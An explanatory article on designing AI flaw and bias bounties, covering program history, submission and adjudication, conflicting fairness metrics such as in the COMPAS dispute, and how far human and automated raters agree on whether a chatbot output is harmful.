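# Designing AI flaw bounties when the definition of a flaw is contested

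## What is an AI flaw bounty, and why is its target hard to define?

An AI flaw bounty is a program that pays outsiders for valid reports of flaws in an AI system. A flaw is behaviour that violates a stated or implied standard, whether or not an attacker is involved. Examples include a hiring model that passes over qualified women and a chatbot that answers requests its developer trained it to refuse. When the target is unfair or discriminatory behaviour, people usually call the program a bias bounty.

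The idea comes from bug bounties in computer security, which pay independent hackers to find and report security holes. Hundreds of organisations, including Google and Starbucks, run them, according to the Algorithmic Justice League, a US research and advocacy group. Bug bounties work in part because hackers and companies mostly agree on what counts as a security hole. If a hacker shows that any customer can read any other customer's data, the company is unlikely to argue that this is acceptable. With AI systems, that agreement is often missing. A submitter (the person or team reporting the flaw) and a developer can agree on every number in a report and still disagree about whether the numbers show anything wrong.

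### A short history

Two writers proposed bounties for bias in 2018. In *We Need Bug Bounties for Bad Algorithms*, the legal scholar Elazari Bar On's main concern was that researchers who probed companies' algorithms for discrimination risked liability under US anti-hacking statutes. Bug bounty contracts generally protected security researchers from being sued, and also paid them. She wanted a similar market for "bias bugs" but expected it to take years, since a biased algorithm did not yet cost a company as much as a data breach. A few months later, Rubinovitz (2018), in *Bias Bounty Programs as a Method of Combatting Bias in AI*, sketched how a company might run such a program, including where to put the submission form on its website. Rubinovitz spent one sentence on what counts as bias, writing that the company would decide according to its own values.

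Twitter ran the first bias bounty in 2021, on its image-cropping algorithm. The market research firm Forrester predicted that many large companies would follow in 2022, but they did not. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) reports a November 2024 search that found five programs, run by Twitter, the US Department of Defense, the security platform Bugcrowd, and two nonprofits, Bias Buccaneers and Humane Intelligence. All five organisers were American and ran their programs as timed contests, and the published prize pools ranged from $7,000 to $24,000. A single researcher did the search, in English only, so it may have missed programs elsewhere.

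Five may also be too high a count. Entrants in the Bias Buccaneers contest built a model to label skin tone, gender and age in synthetic faces, and in one Humane Intelligence contest they trained a classifier to spot extremist images. Both tools are useful, but neither group was reporting a flaw in someone else's system. The Department of Defense contest was closer to an ordinary bounty. Members of the public questioned a language model through a chat window, and the winner, Keith Hoodlet, showed among other things that the model tended to treat superior officers as men.

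A few programs have appeared since the search. Humane Intelligence ran a fourth set of challenges in October and November 2025, on how well video-conferencing tools serve neurodivergent people, and then moved its program to Zindi, a data science competition platform. Zindi's *Bias Bounty Mapping Equity Challenge* (2026) asked entrants to measure how poorly open map data cover US communities exposed to climate risk. Its dates were 28 August to 31 October, and its prize pool was $10,000. The organisers ranked entries by prediction error. Each entry also received a bias scorecard that did not affect its rank, but $500 of the prize money was for the best discovery of a bias that the automatic scoring had missed. On its *Bias Bounty* page, Humane Intelligence has listed further undated bounties, with Digital Green on a farming chatbot and with Tattle Civic Tech on online gender-based abuse.

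In March 2026, the mobile industry body GSMA and Zindi announced a contest to find weaknesses in language models used in Africa (Tech.Africa, *GSMA and Zindi launch AI safety challenge to stress-test language models*, 2026). The contest covers safety in general, not only bias.

### Flaws and vulnerabilities

Security bounties pay for reports of vulnerabilities, a term with a settled definition. The CVE program, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, defines a vulnerability as a problem resulting from a weakness that someone can exploit, causing damage to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) pointed out that many serious complaints about bias do not fit this definition. They proposed "flaw" for the wider category and defined it as unexpected behaviour outside the defined intent and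 scope of a model's design.

Two cases from the AI Incident Database show why the wider word "flaw" is useful. In both, lawyers filed court briefs containing case law that a language model had made up. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024), who ran a flaw bounty at the hacking conference DEF CON, note in *To Err is AI* that both cases harmed the lawyers, their clients and the courts, although neither involved an attack.

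Newer definitions are even looser. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as any conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The difference matters when, for example, a developer has never published anything about sex discrimination. The narrower definition requires a submitter to point to some intent that the developer has defined, whereas an implied policy is enough under the broader one, so somebody has to decide what was implied.

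Companies set their own boundaries between security vulnerabilities and other AI flaws. OpenAI's policy on vulnerability identifiers covers technical weaknesses and excludes model behaviour, such as invented facts and evasion of content rules. Its *Safety Bug Bounty* pays for some abuse and safety risks that do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. Staff from both of its bounty programs sort incoming reports and can transfer them between the two, which suggests that the company does not expect submitters to choose the right category.

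### The life of a report

Suppose a company sells a model that scores job applications, and employers interview everyone above a cut-off. The company opens a bounty for "unfair treatment of applicants" by this model. That phrase sets the program's scope, meaning the systems and kinds of flaw it accepts reports about.

A submitter notices that a strong application from a woman scored below the cut-off. She replaces only the name, using a man's, and the score rises above the cut-off. She then obtains 800 past applications from an employer, half from men and half from women, with recruiters' ratings of which applicants were qualified. She runs all the applications through the model and writes up the results.

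Her first task is the submission form. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting problems with AI, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Longer forms speed up the recipient's work but discourage submitters. Developers told them that to fix a problem, they need to know which model and version the submitter used, how they accessed it, and sometimes in which country, because the law differs. Submitters may not know the version because, as Cattell and colleagues observe, companies that host their own models often change them without any version number that users can see.

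The next step is triage, in which staff decide which reports merit full review. They check whether each report is in scope, whether it is new, and whether its data match its claim. McGregor and colleagues did this in layers, starting with the checks that took the least effort, and sent most reports back at the first layer.

A report that survives goes to adjudication, the decision on whether it is valid and what it earns. For a security hole, an adjudicator can often follow the submitter's steps and see whether they work. But to judge the hiring report, someone has to rerun the 800 applications, ask how the employer chose them, and look at how the recruiters arrived at their ratings. McGregor and colleagues compare judging a flaw report to a small peer review, because the report is a scientific argument.

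If the company accepts the argument, it pays and then has to do something about the model. Security teams usually know what a repair looks like, but an AI company might retrain the model, change its architecture or redefine what it is for, according to Cattell and colleagues. The Algorithmic Justice League warns that organisations need "digestive systems", meaning people and procedures that can rank findings and act on them. Without them, a bounty produces valid reports but the model doesn't change.

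The last step is disclosure. By security custom, the submitter keeps the problem private until the company has had time to fix it, and then the public learns of it. With a hosted model, the company may have changed the model by then, and nobody outside the company can reproduce the original result after that.

### What an organiser can set in advance

In January 2022 Josh Kenway and colleagues at the Algorithmic Justice League published a study of how bug bounties might work for algorithmic harm. It lists "design levers", the choices open to whoever runs a program. Kucenko and colleagues later used this list to compare the five bias bounties. The right-hand column below gives the invented hiring company's choices.

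| Lever | Possible settings | The hiring company's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Target organisations | Only those that have agreed to receive reports, or any | Itself |
| Participation | Anyone, or invited researchers only | Anyone |
| Pay | None, a bounty per finding, a contract, or a salary | $2,000 per valid report |
| Disclosure | Free publication after a set time, publication in coordination with the company, or none | Free publication after 90 days |
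| Management | The organiser, an outside platform, or both | A platform takes in reports, the company judges them |
| Duration | Ongoing or time-limited | Ongoing |
| Access | From "closed box" (public tools only) to "open box" (extra technical or organisational access) | Closed box |
| Scope | From a few systems and kinds of problem to all of them | Unfair treatment of applicants by the hiring model |

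A bounty differs from red teaming and unpaid reporting because it pays only for findings accepted as flaws. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail to learn how it fails. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) describes the AI version as structured testing, typically in a controlled environment and with the developer's collaboration. Contract testers receive their fee whatever they find, so they can report a debatable finding as debatable. Unpaid channels such as the AI Incident Database take reports about any company's system, and someone whose report is rejected loses some time but no payment. In a bounty, deciding whether something is a flaw also determines who gets paid, so the person reporting it and the organisation paying both have a reason to dispute the decision.

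The levers matter a good deal for fairness to submitters. The Algorithmic Justice League found that bug bounty platforms usually let the target company block publication, and that depending on those companies for income tends to skew the platforms' decisions. But the hiring company has filled in every row of the table and still has not defined a flaw. A submitter who reads "unfair treatment of applicants" knows where to look but not what would count as a finding. Kucenko and colleagues list the difficulty of defining bias among the obstacles to wider adoption, because a definition has to be precise enough to guide people without excluding biases that the organiser never thought of.

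### Four disputes over one report

Some flaws are easy to define. In November 2026 GPTZero, which sells a detector of AI-written text, offered $1,000 to the first person to produce an unmodified human text of 750 words, from 2020 or earlier, that its new detector labels as AI. It also pays $100 for each accepted example of 300 words of published human writing. For the larger prize, the adjudicator can rely mainly on the text's date to establish that a human wrote it. A single example is enough to win, even though GPTZero already expects some errors and puts its false-positive rate at under 1 in 50,000.

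The hiring company has no such luck. Here is what the submitter found in her 800 applications.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 400 | 400 |
| Qualified, by the recruiters' ratings | 200 | 100 |
| Above the cut-off | 200 | 90 |
| Qualified and above the cut-off | 160 | 72 |

It is unclear whether one pair of applications that differ only in the name is enough to earn the bounty, or whether she must show a systematic failure, one that recurs across a defined class of inputs. Cattell and colleagues use a spam filter to explain why a bounty might demand more than one example. Everyone expects a filter to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message is of little use, but an easy recipe for getting messages past the filter is useful. Cattell and colleagues also accept that a developer may find some failures intolerable even once, and they see no way to decide where a given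 failure falls between these extremes except case by case. The pair of applications isolates the cause better than most single examples do, because only the name changed, but it doesn't show how often the same thing happens.

The 800 applications were meant to answer that, but they also raise the question of how large a gap must be to count as a flaw. Of the qualified applicants, 40 of 200 men (20%) and 28 of 100 women (28%) fell below the cut-off. With samples this small, the gap of 8 percentage points could be due to chance, since a standard 95% interval runs from about 2 points in women's favour to 18 points against them. With ten times as many applications in the same proportions, the interval would shrink to roughly 5 to 11 points against women, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. The company would still have to decide whether a gap of that size is worth $2,000. If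 it pays for any gap, it will have to keep paying indefinitely, because hardly any model produces exactly equal rates. If it pays only for gaps of at least 10 points, it treats an 8-point gap as acceptable, which may be hard to defend in public.

All these figures also depend on someone's judgement of who was qualified. Suppose a second panel of recruiters judged 20 more of the women below the cut-off to be qualified. The share of qualified women that the model missed would rise from 28% to 40%, with no change to the model. People also disagree about who should rule on the report as a whole. Rubinovitz would have left it to the company, while Cattell and colleagues want an independent panel to mediate disputes. Participants in a workshop on queer perspectives, summarised by Kucenko and colleagues, saw a conflict of interest in companies running their own bias bounties and wanted the affected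 communities to own them. Submitters and companies have reason to distrust each other. Cattell and colleagues point out that a submitter can assemble a damning report about a system that is working as intended, and that a company can dismiss a good report on statistical grounds that no outsider can check.

Even with all of that settled, the two sides may be measuring different things. The submitter's target property, meaning the property whose violation the program is supposed to pay for, is that qualified men and qualified women should have the same chance of getting through. The model fails that test, because 80% of qualified men got through and only 72% of qualified women did. The company replies that employers buy a shortlist, and that the men and women on it should be equally likely to be qualified. The model passes that test exactly, since 160 of the 200 men above the cut-off were qualified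 and so were 72 of the 90 women, which is 80% in both cases. An advocate for the applicants might set the recruiters' ratings aside and point out, also correctly and from the same table, that half the men got an interview and fewer than a quarter of the women did.

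## What happens to a bias bounty when fairness metrics conflict?

The submitter, the company and the applicants' advocate each relied on a different fairness metric, a number that compares how a model treats two groups. Researchers have proposed dozens, but most of those that come up in disputes are built from three rates, which apply to any model that flags some people and not others. The flag might mean "interview this applicant" or "this defendant is high risk", and the outcome is what the model is meant to predict, such as being qualified or reoffending.

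- The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags anyway. In the hiring table, 40 of the 200 unqualified men scored above the cut-off (20%), as did 18 of the 300 unqualified women (6%).
- The miss rate, which technical papers call the false negative rate, is the share of people with the outcome whom the model fails to flag. It was 20% for men and 28% for women.
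- The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. It was 80% for both.

A model has equal error rates if its false positive rate and its miss rate are both the same across groups. The submitter compared miss rates, so she was asking for only the second of these conditions. The company defended the model on the grounds of predictive parity, which requires the same positive predictive value (PPV) in both groups. The advocate wanted statistical parity, under which the model flags the same share of each group.

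Calibration is similar to predictive parity but applies to models that give scores. It requires that, among people with the same score, the same share of each group has the outcome. Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity at a given cut-off. This can happen when one group's members cluster just above the cut-off while the other's score well above it.

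### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known dispute over these definitions concerns COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants in the US from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica accused it of bias against Black defendants. Its reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, which used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial, and checked which defendants were arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts defendants who scored above 4 as flagged and reports a false positive rate of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. The false negative rate was higher for white defendants, at 48% compared with 28% for Black defendants.

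Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. By ProPublica's own counts, 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants were arrested again. Other critics of ProPublica's analysis argued that the scores were calibrated. Chouldechova analysed the same data and found that both defences held, at least approximately.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a processing error had raised the two-year reoffending rate in ProPublica's data from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorts the PPVs but barely changes the false positive and miss rates, so it doesn't overturn ProPublica's main finding. An adjudicator on a bias bounty would need to know which metrics a data error affects, because the same error can invalidate a report about PPV but not one about error rates.

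### Why the definitions conflict

Chouldechova showed that no adjustment to COMPAS could have satisfied both sides, short of near-perfect prediction. The argument only needs counting. Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN of them have the outcome. If FNR is the miss rate, the model flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them correctly. If a share PPV of all flags is correct, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

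FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same miss rate, the last two factors are identical, so the group with the higher base rate must have a higher false positive rate. The false positive rates can be equal in two useful cases, when the groups have the same base rate or when the model never flags anyone wrongly.

In ProPublica's data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If COMPAS's PPV and miss rate for each group had matched its overall rates (61% and 37%), the false positive rates would have been 42% and 26%. Most of the gap that ProPublica found would have remained.

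Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They set three conditions:

- In each group, 30% of the people with a score of 30% have the outcome, and likewise for every other score.
- People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

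All three can hold together only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. They can nearly hold only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The proof applies to any method of producing the scores, including human judgment.

Since equal base rates can remove the conflict between fairness metrics, a company might be tempted to create them by resampling its test data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports that Sariola and colleagues tried this with hiring data. The usual measures appeared to reach parity, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers measured it with data from an audit study.

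### A bounty that never runs out of reports

Suppose a bounty pays for "any unfair difference between groups" in a model that picks people for fraud investigations. Groups A and B each have 1,000 people. Half of group A and a fifth of group B have committed fraud. In both groups, 70% of the people the model picks have committed fraud (its positive predictive value, or PPV), and the model misses 30% of the people who have committed fraud (its miss rate).

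| | Group A | Group B | Group B after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed fraud | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 140 | 140 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 60 | 240 |
| Miss rate | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% | 30% |
| PPV | 70% | 70% | 37% |

A submitter reports that innocent people in group A are four times as likely to face an investigation as innocent people in group B. The company pays, and then lowers the threshold for flagging group B until the false positive rates match. This example assumes, for simplicity, that the change catches no extra fraud. The next submitter reports that a flag is now correct 70% of the time in group A and only 37% of the time in group B. The change also put 180 more innocent people in group B under investigation and helped nobody in group A.

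The company could have flagged fewer people in group A instead. But lowering that group's false positive rate to 7.5% while keeping the PPV at 70% would mean missing 82.5% of the fraud in group A, compared with 30% in group B, and someone could report that gap too. All three versions of the model flag different shares of the two groups, so a submitter who favours statistical parity could report any of them. As long as the program accepts any fairness metric, the company can keep repairing the model and paying for new reports.

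Adding more approved metrics does not solve this in principle. Smola and Smola (2026) proved in *The Pokémon Theorem* that a model can pass every criterion on a finite list and still violate another, provided the two groups' data differ at all, even if their base rates are equal. Roughly, many fairness criteria compare the average of some quantity in the two groups, and if the data differ, some quantity will always have different averages.

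However, the theorem guarantees only that a violated criterion exists. That criterion may be an odd mixture of features that nobody would call unfair, and an adjudicator could reasonably reject it. On the COMPAS data, the remaining difference was too small to measure after only two criteria, but these were mathematically optimal criteria rather than the familiar metrics.

### Naming one metric

The simplest remedy is to name the fairness metric in the bounty's rules. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) supports this on the grounds that most systems must be unfair by at least one legitimate standard, so developers should choose the standard carefully and be open about the trade-off. Smola and Smola suggest that equal error rates may matter most in criminal justice and equal selection rates in hiring.

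The rules have to specify the rate's denominator. In the fraud example, "wrongly flagged at equal rates" could refer to the share of innocent people whom the model flags (30% and 7.5%), the share of flags that are wrong (30% in both groups), or the share of the whole group that is innocent and flagged (15% and 6%).

Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city government chose a fairness metric for Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. Officials wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations equally across groups. In a test in May 2022, the first model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The team reweighted the training data until the model was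 equally likely to wrongly flag Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Some biases remained in the live pilot, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system.

So even with one metric, participants could file a report for every pair of groups, and a gap that a developer has closed on old data can reopen on new applicants. The metric may also be poorly chosen. Emily Black, Rakshit Naidu and colleagues warned in a 2023 paper, reprinted in Black and Stoyanovich's *Responsibility in the Data Science Lifecycle*, that practitioners often enforce a somewhat arbitrary metric on a finished system. This often has little practical effect and sometimes worsens the disparity they meant to reduce.

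### Setting a tolerance

Exact equality is more than most people ask for. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) tested how often approximate equality is possible. They took 16 prediction tasks from five real datasets, including Ukrainian school exams and Taiwanese loans, and paired them with attributes such as sex and race to get 32 cases. In each case they looked for a set of people to flag that would keep the false positive rate, miss rate and PPV all close across groups without lowering the PPV. They found such a set in 29 of the 32 cases, at least for some number of flags.

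Overall, the results suggest that a tolerance of 5 percentage points can work when base rates differ by up to 10 points, and sometimes by up to 20. Factors other than this gap also matter. On a German exam with an overall base rate of 11%, rural and urban pupils' base rates differed by 18 points and no selection worked. For commuting times in New York, racial groups' base rates differed by 21 points but were closer to 50%, and anywhere from 5% to 55% of people could be flagged fairly.

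This is encouraging for anyone designing a bounty, but the result shows only that a fair selection can exist. Bell and colleagues searched for one using the true outcomes, which a deployed model doesn't have, and they left open how to find a model that would make that selection.

They also found that fairness is easier to achieve with more accurate models, as the fraud example shows. If the PPV rose from 70% to 92% in both groups and the miss rate stayed at 30%, the false positive rates would fall to 6.1% and 1.5%. The gap would shrink from 22.5 points to 4.6, which is within a 5-point tolerance.

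The gap would still be fourfold. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) measures fairness by ratios because they stay meaningful for rare events and match the way some regulations work. By that standard, the better model is no fairer than the old one. When two groups have equal PPVs and equal miss rates, the ratio of their false positive rates depends only on their base rates. A developer can meet a tolerance stated in percentage points by building a more accurate model, but greater accuracy won't change the ratio unless it eliminates false positives. A bounty with a tolerance of "within 5 points" is therefore very different from one with a tolerance of "within 20%".

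Smola and Smola's work also gives a way to check whether a tolerance is realistic. A model's separation is the share of guilty people it flags minus the share of innocent people it flags. The gap in selection rates plus the larger of the gaps in false positive and miss rates must be at least the separation times the gap in base rates. In the fraud example, the base rates differ by 30 points. If the rules allow gaps of 5 points in selection rates and 5 in error rates, separation can't exceed 33 points in either group. The example model's separation is 40 points in group A and 62.5 in group B, so neither it nor any model that separates people as well could pass.

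Bell and colleagues recommend setting the tolerance in advance, in consultation with stakeholders and subject experts. In a bounty, setting it early also protects submitters, because a company that sets the tolerance after seeing a report can set it just above the reported gap.

### Paying only for improvements

A program could pay for changes to the model that improve one metric without worsening another, instead of paying for gaps. It would then pay nothing for lowering the threshold in group B, because that reduced the PPV. Rodolfa and colleagues, cited by Bell and colleagues, made this kind of improvement in four public policy problems, evening out miss rates without sacrificing PPV.

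The nearest real precedent comes from US lending. In 2020 the lender Upstart, the civil rights organisation NAACP and the law firm Relman Colfax agreed to investigate racial discrimination in Upstart's model, which used information such as the college an applicant had attended. The investigators found a legally relevant gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants. They then searched for a "less discriminatory alternative" by building and testing models with different combinations of inputs. The one they found performed somewhat worse, but Relman Colfax argued that the drop was small enough to count as equivalent performance. The rules on what counts as equivalent are unsettled, according to the paper in Black and Stoyanovich's reader. By the time the search ended, Upstart had updated its model.

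A bounty that insisted on no loss would have paid nothing for that work. Such a bounty also requires more access than most bounties give, since someone who can only query the hiring model can't retrain it. And if every improvement involves some loss, reporting a large gap earns nothing, however unfair the gap looks to the people it disadvantages. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, avoid the trade-off differently, by making accuracy on every subgroup the target.

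### Taking the metric from law or from costs

For some systems, the law already favours a metric. Under the four-fifths rule in US employment discrimination law, a selection rate for a protected group below 80% of the rate for the most favoured group counts as evidence of adverse impact. The hiring model selected 22.5% of women and 50% of men, so the women's rate was 45% of the men's. Under this rule, the advocate has the strongest report, and the company cannot rebut it by pointing to equal PPVs.

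But the ratio is only evidence. In the Upstart case, the argument then moved on to whether a less discriminatory model would serve the same purpose. The rule also doesn't carry over easily to other uses. Chouldechova considers statistical parity well suited to employment but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. The law can also make a model harder to fix. Upstart's investigators set aside many standard fairness techniques partly because some, such as using a different model for each protected class, could create a separate legal risk in lending.

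An organiser could also start from the harm each error does. Chouldechova cites estimates for criminal justice in which a miss does between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much harm as a false positive. Weighting errors by harm can settle some disputes. Lowering the bar for group B added 180 wrongful investigations and caught no fraud, so it was a bad change whatever the weights. Cutting group A's false positive rate to 7.5% would spare about 112 innocent people and miss about 262 more cases of fraud. That is worth doing only if a wrongful investigation is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a missed fraud.

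People also disagree about how much harm each kind of error does. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) describes a survey in which Stevenson and Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. They concluded that even short detention does so much harm that no existing risk tool can identify defendants who warrant it. The estimates that Chouldechova cites suggest the opposite. Minimising total harm also does little to ensure fairness between groups, because one group could bear most of the harm that remains.

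Of these options, a named metric with a tolerance fixed in advance seems the most workable for a bounty, with both taken from the law where possible. The organiser is still making a value judgement, but submitters can see it before they start work.

### Whether the system should exist

Narayanan thinks the debate about metrics is too narrow. He asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. People could still object to jailing defendants for crimes they might commit, or to scores that defendants can't understand or challenge. He treats fairness metrics as diagnostics that may reveal a discriminatory system, never as constraints to satisfy. He thinks democratic politics should decide how much disparity is acceptable.

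His criticism of hiring software applies to the hiring company's bounty. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows none has let independent auditors check whether the products predict job performance. When journalists tested one video-interview tool, adding a bookshelf to the background of the same video raised the score considerably. A bounty for "unfair treatment of applicants" might well reject that finding because it doesn't show discrimination against a protected group. An organiser can fix this by including validity in the bounty's scope and paying for evidence that the scores don't measure what the company claims they do.

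Other objections are harder to accommodate. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026), which covers nine countries, calls risk profiling a smokescreen for structural discrimination and inequality. Nearly thirty Dutch organisations, including government bodies and NGOs, have been more permissive. According to Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, they wrote a non-binding agreement on how to use profiling algorithms responsibly.

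Before its pilot began, Amsterdam heard the more radical objection from its Participation Council, a committee that includes welfare recipients and their advocates. The council's comments led the city to drop some variables, such as age, but in March 2022 the council asked it to discontinue the experiment altogether, arguing that the algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead. The objection would have been out of scope for a bounty on the city's chosen metric, because it would have applied just as well to a model that wrongly flagged every group at the same rate.

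## How far do people and automated judges agree that an output is harmful?

In a bounty for harmful outputs, a submitter sends in something a chatbot wrote, and an adjudicator decides whether it is harmful, usually using a rubric (a written list of criteria). The verdict depends on which criteria are on the list and who applies them, whereas two people who disagree about fairness metrics can still calculate the same numbers from the same table.

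### What goes into a rubric

Most rubrics for harmful outputs combine some of four criteria: whether the model refused, whether its answer would work, how bad the result would be, and whether the user had a bad purpose.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, used a five-level scale from outright refusal (level 1) to full compliance (level 5), and counted everything from level 3 (partial compliance) upwards as harmful. Human labellers judged the model's willingness to help, not its accuracy, so malicious code that would never run could still count as harmful. Some people might not accept this, because earlier studies cited in the audit found that many supposed successes against models' safeguards were made-up or useless instructions.

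Other researchers put more weight on consequences or on the user's intent. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had psychiatrists rate the severity of potential harm separately from its likelihood. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) found that safety classifiers became more accurate when their training data included human-written descriptions of what each user seemed to want.

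Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get into a cinema without paying. It replies that they should buy a ticket, but that they could walk in backwards through the exit so that the staff think they are leaving. On the refusal scale this is level 4, compliance with reservations, so the output is harmful. A second rubric scores usability and severity from 1 to 5 and counts an output as harmful only if both scores are at least 3. The advice scores 1 on both, because it won't work and the cinema would lose only the price of a ticket if it did, so under this rubric the output is harmless.

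The submitter earns the full bounty under one rubric and nothing under the other, although both adjudicators understood the output. If the user had said the trick was for a comedy script, a rubric that considered purpose might also have excused the answer.

### A statistic for agreement

Even with a single rubric, raters disagree. The simplest measure is the percentage of outputs on which they give the same verdict, but this can flatter them. Two people who call nearly everything safe will agree most of the time without reading anything. Researchers therefore use statistics that correct for chance, such as Krippendorff's alpha:

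α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The chance figure is the disagreement expected if all the ratings were shuffled at random among the outputs. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative when raters disagree more than chance would predict. On a graded scale, it can count a three-step gap as worse than a one-step gap. By the usual convention, which Jafari and colleagues follow, 0.80 is good and anything below 0.67 is too unreliable to support conclusions.

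Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 outputs and disagree about 10 of them. If each reviewer called 50 outputs harmful, chance disagreement would be about 50%, and alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.50 = 0.80. If each called only 10 harmful, chance disagreement would be about 18%, and alpha drops to 0.44, even though the reviewers still agree on 90% of outputs. In the second case, both reviewers called only 5 outputs harmful out of the 15 that at least one of them did. That is poor agreement if those 15 are the outputs that might earn money.

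Alpha can also look very low when almost every output is safe and the raters disagree on only a few. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) therefore reports a second statistic meant for lopsided data. Many papers use Cohen's kappa, which makes the same kind of correction for two raters and has the same scale.

### How much people disagree

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure this disagreement properly. It used 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In the US, 123 people rated every conversation, though 19 of the raters were later dropped for poor work. For each conversation, raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a single "yes" made that person's overall rating "unsafe". About a third of the ratings were unsafe, just over 60% were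 safe, and the rest were unsure.

An in-house safety expert also labelled each conversation and disagreed with the crowd's majority view in 34% of cases. In 30% of cases the expert called the conversation unsafe and the crowd called it safe, and in 4% the reverse. A bounty that used a crowd instead of experts would have rejected many reports that the experts would have accepted.

Annotators have continued to disagree in later work. *DisaBench* (2026), which tests language models for harms to disabled people, had two annotators judge each of 525 responses. Their average kappa was 0.31, and they disagreed about 143 responses. Where they agreed, they called 17.5% of the responses harmful. Another rater settled the disputes and judged 57 of the 143 harmful. This raised the overall rate to 23.6%, or about 124 responses, so nearly half of the harmful verdicts depended on one person's decision.

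When the annotators rated the prompts, they still ranked the categories of harm in almost exactly the same order, and differed mainly in how high they placed everything on the scale. *Paved with True Intents* and *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* similarly report that people who disagree on a graded scale are usually one step apart. That difference hardly affects a research average, but in a bounty it may determine whether a submission earns $2,000 or nothing.

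People disagree most about cases of middling to high harm. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harm of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. Their ratings varied most for requests that the researchers had designed to fall between 0.4 and 0.8 on a harm scale from 0 to 1.

Li and colleagues and several of the other research teams deliberately chose many borderline requests, so their results overstate how much people disagree about ordinary outputs. However, the reports that reach a bounty's adjudicators are not ordinary either, because triage has already removed the obvious failures and the obvious successes don't need a panel.

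### Careless raters and sincere ones

Some disagreement comes from careless rating. Aroyo and colleagues dropped raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label, but said more research was needed to separate sincere disagreement from error. The distinction matters because random mistakes tend to cancel out when an organiser adds raters, but consistent differences between groups do not. If one group regularly sees more harm than another, adding raters makes the average more precise, but it still depends on the mix of people.

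*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether harm ratings differ between demographic groups, using a panel of 637 raters balanced across 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. Each of 1,000 AI-generated images received 20 to 30 or more ratings. Overall agreement was only 0.24, partly because the researchers had favoured images on which earlier raters had split. Women tended to give higher harm scores than men (a probability of 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference), as did Black raters compared with white raters (0.57). These differences are statistically solid but small. Some narrower groups were more distinctive. Young Black raters, for example, agreed with each other about 1.4 times as much as they agreed with everyone else.

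Li and colleagues also found that raters' traits had modest effects. Features of the request, such as whether it involved harm to children, explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% on their own and 7% when the model included combinations of traits. The study's design limited how much traits could explain, since most of the variation was between requests. Still, an organiser who recruits a diverse panel shouldn't expect demographics to predict how any particular member will vote.

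Even experts can disagree widely in good faith. In a study by Jafari and colleagues, three psychiatrists attended a 90-minute session to calibrate their ratings and then independently scored 360 chatbot responses about mental health on eight scales. Agreement was poor on all eight. It was worst (alpha = −0.203) on "boundaries", which measured how clear the response was about the limits of an AI system.

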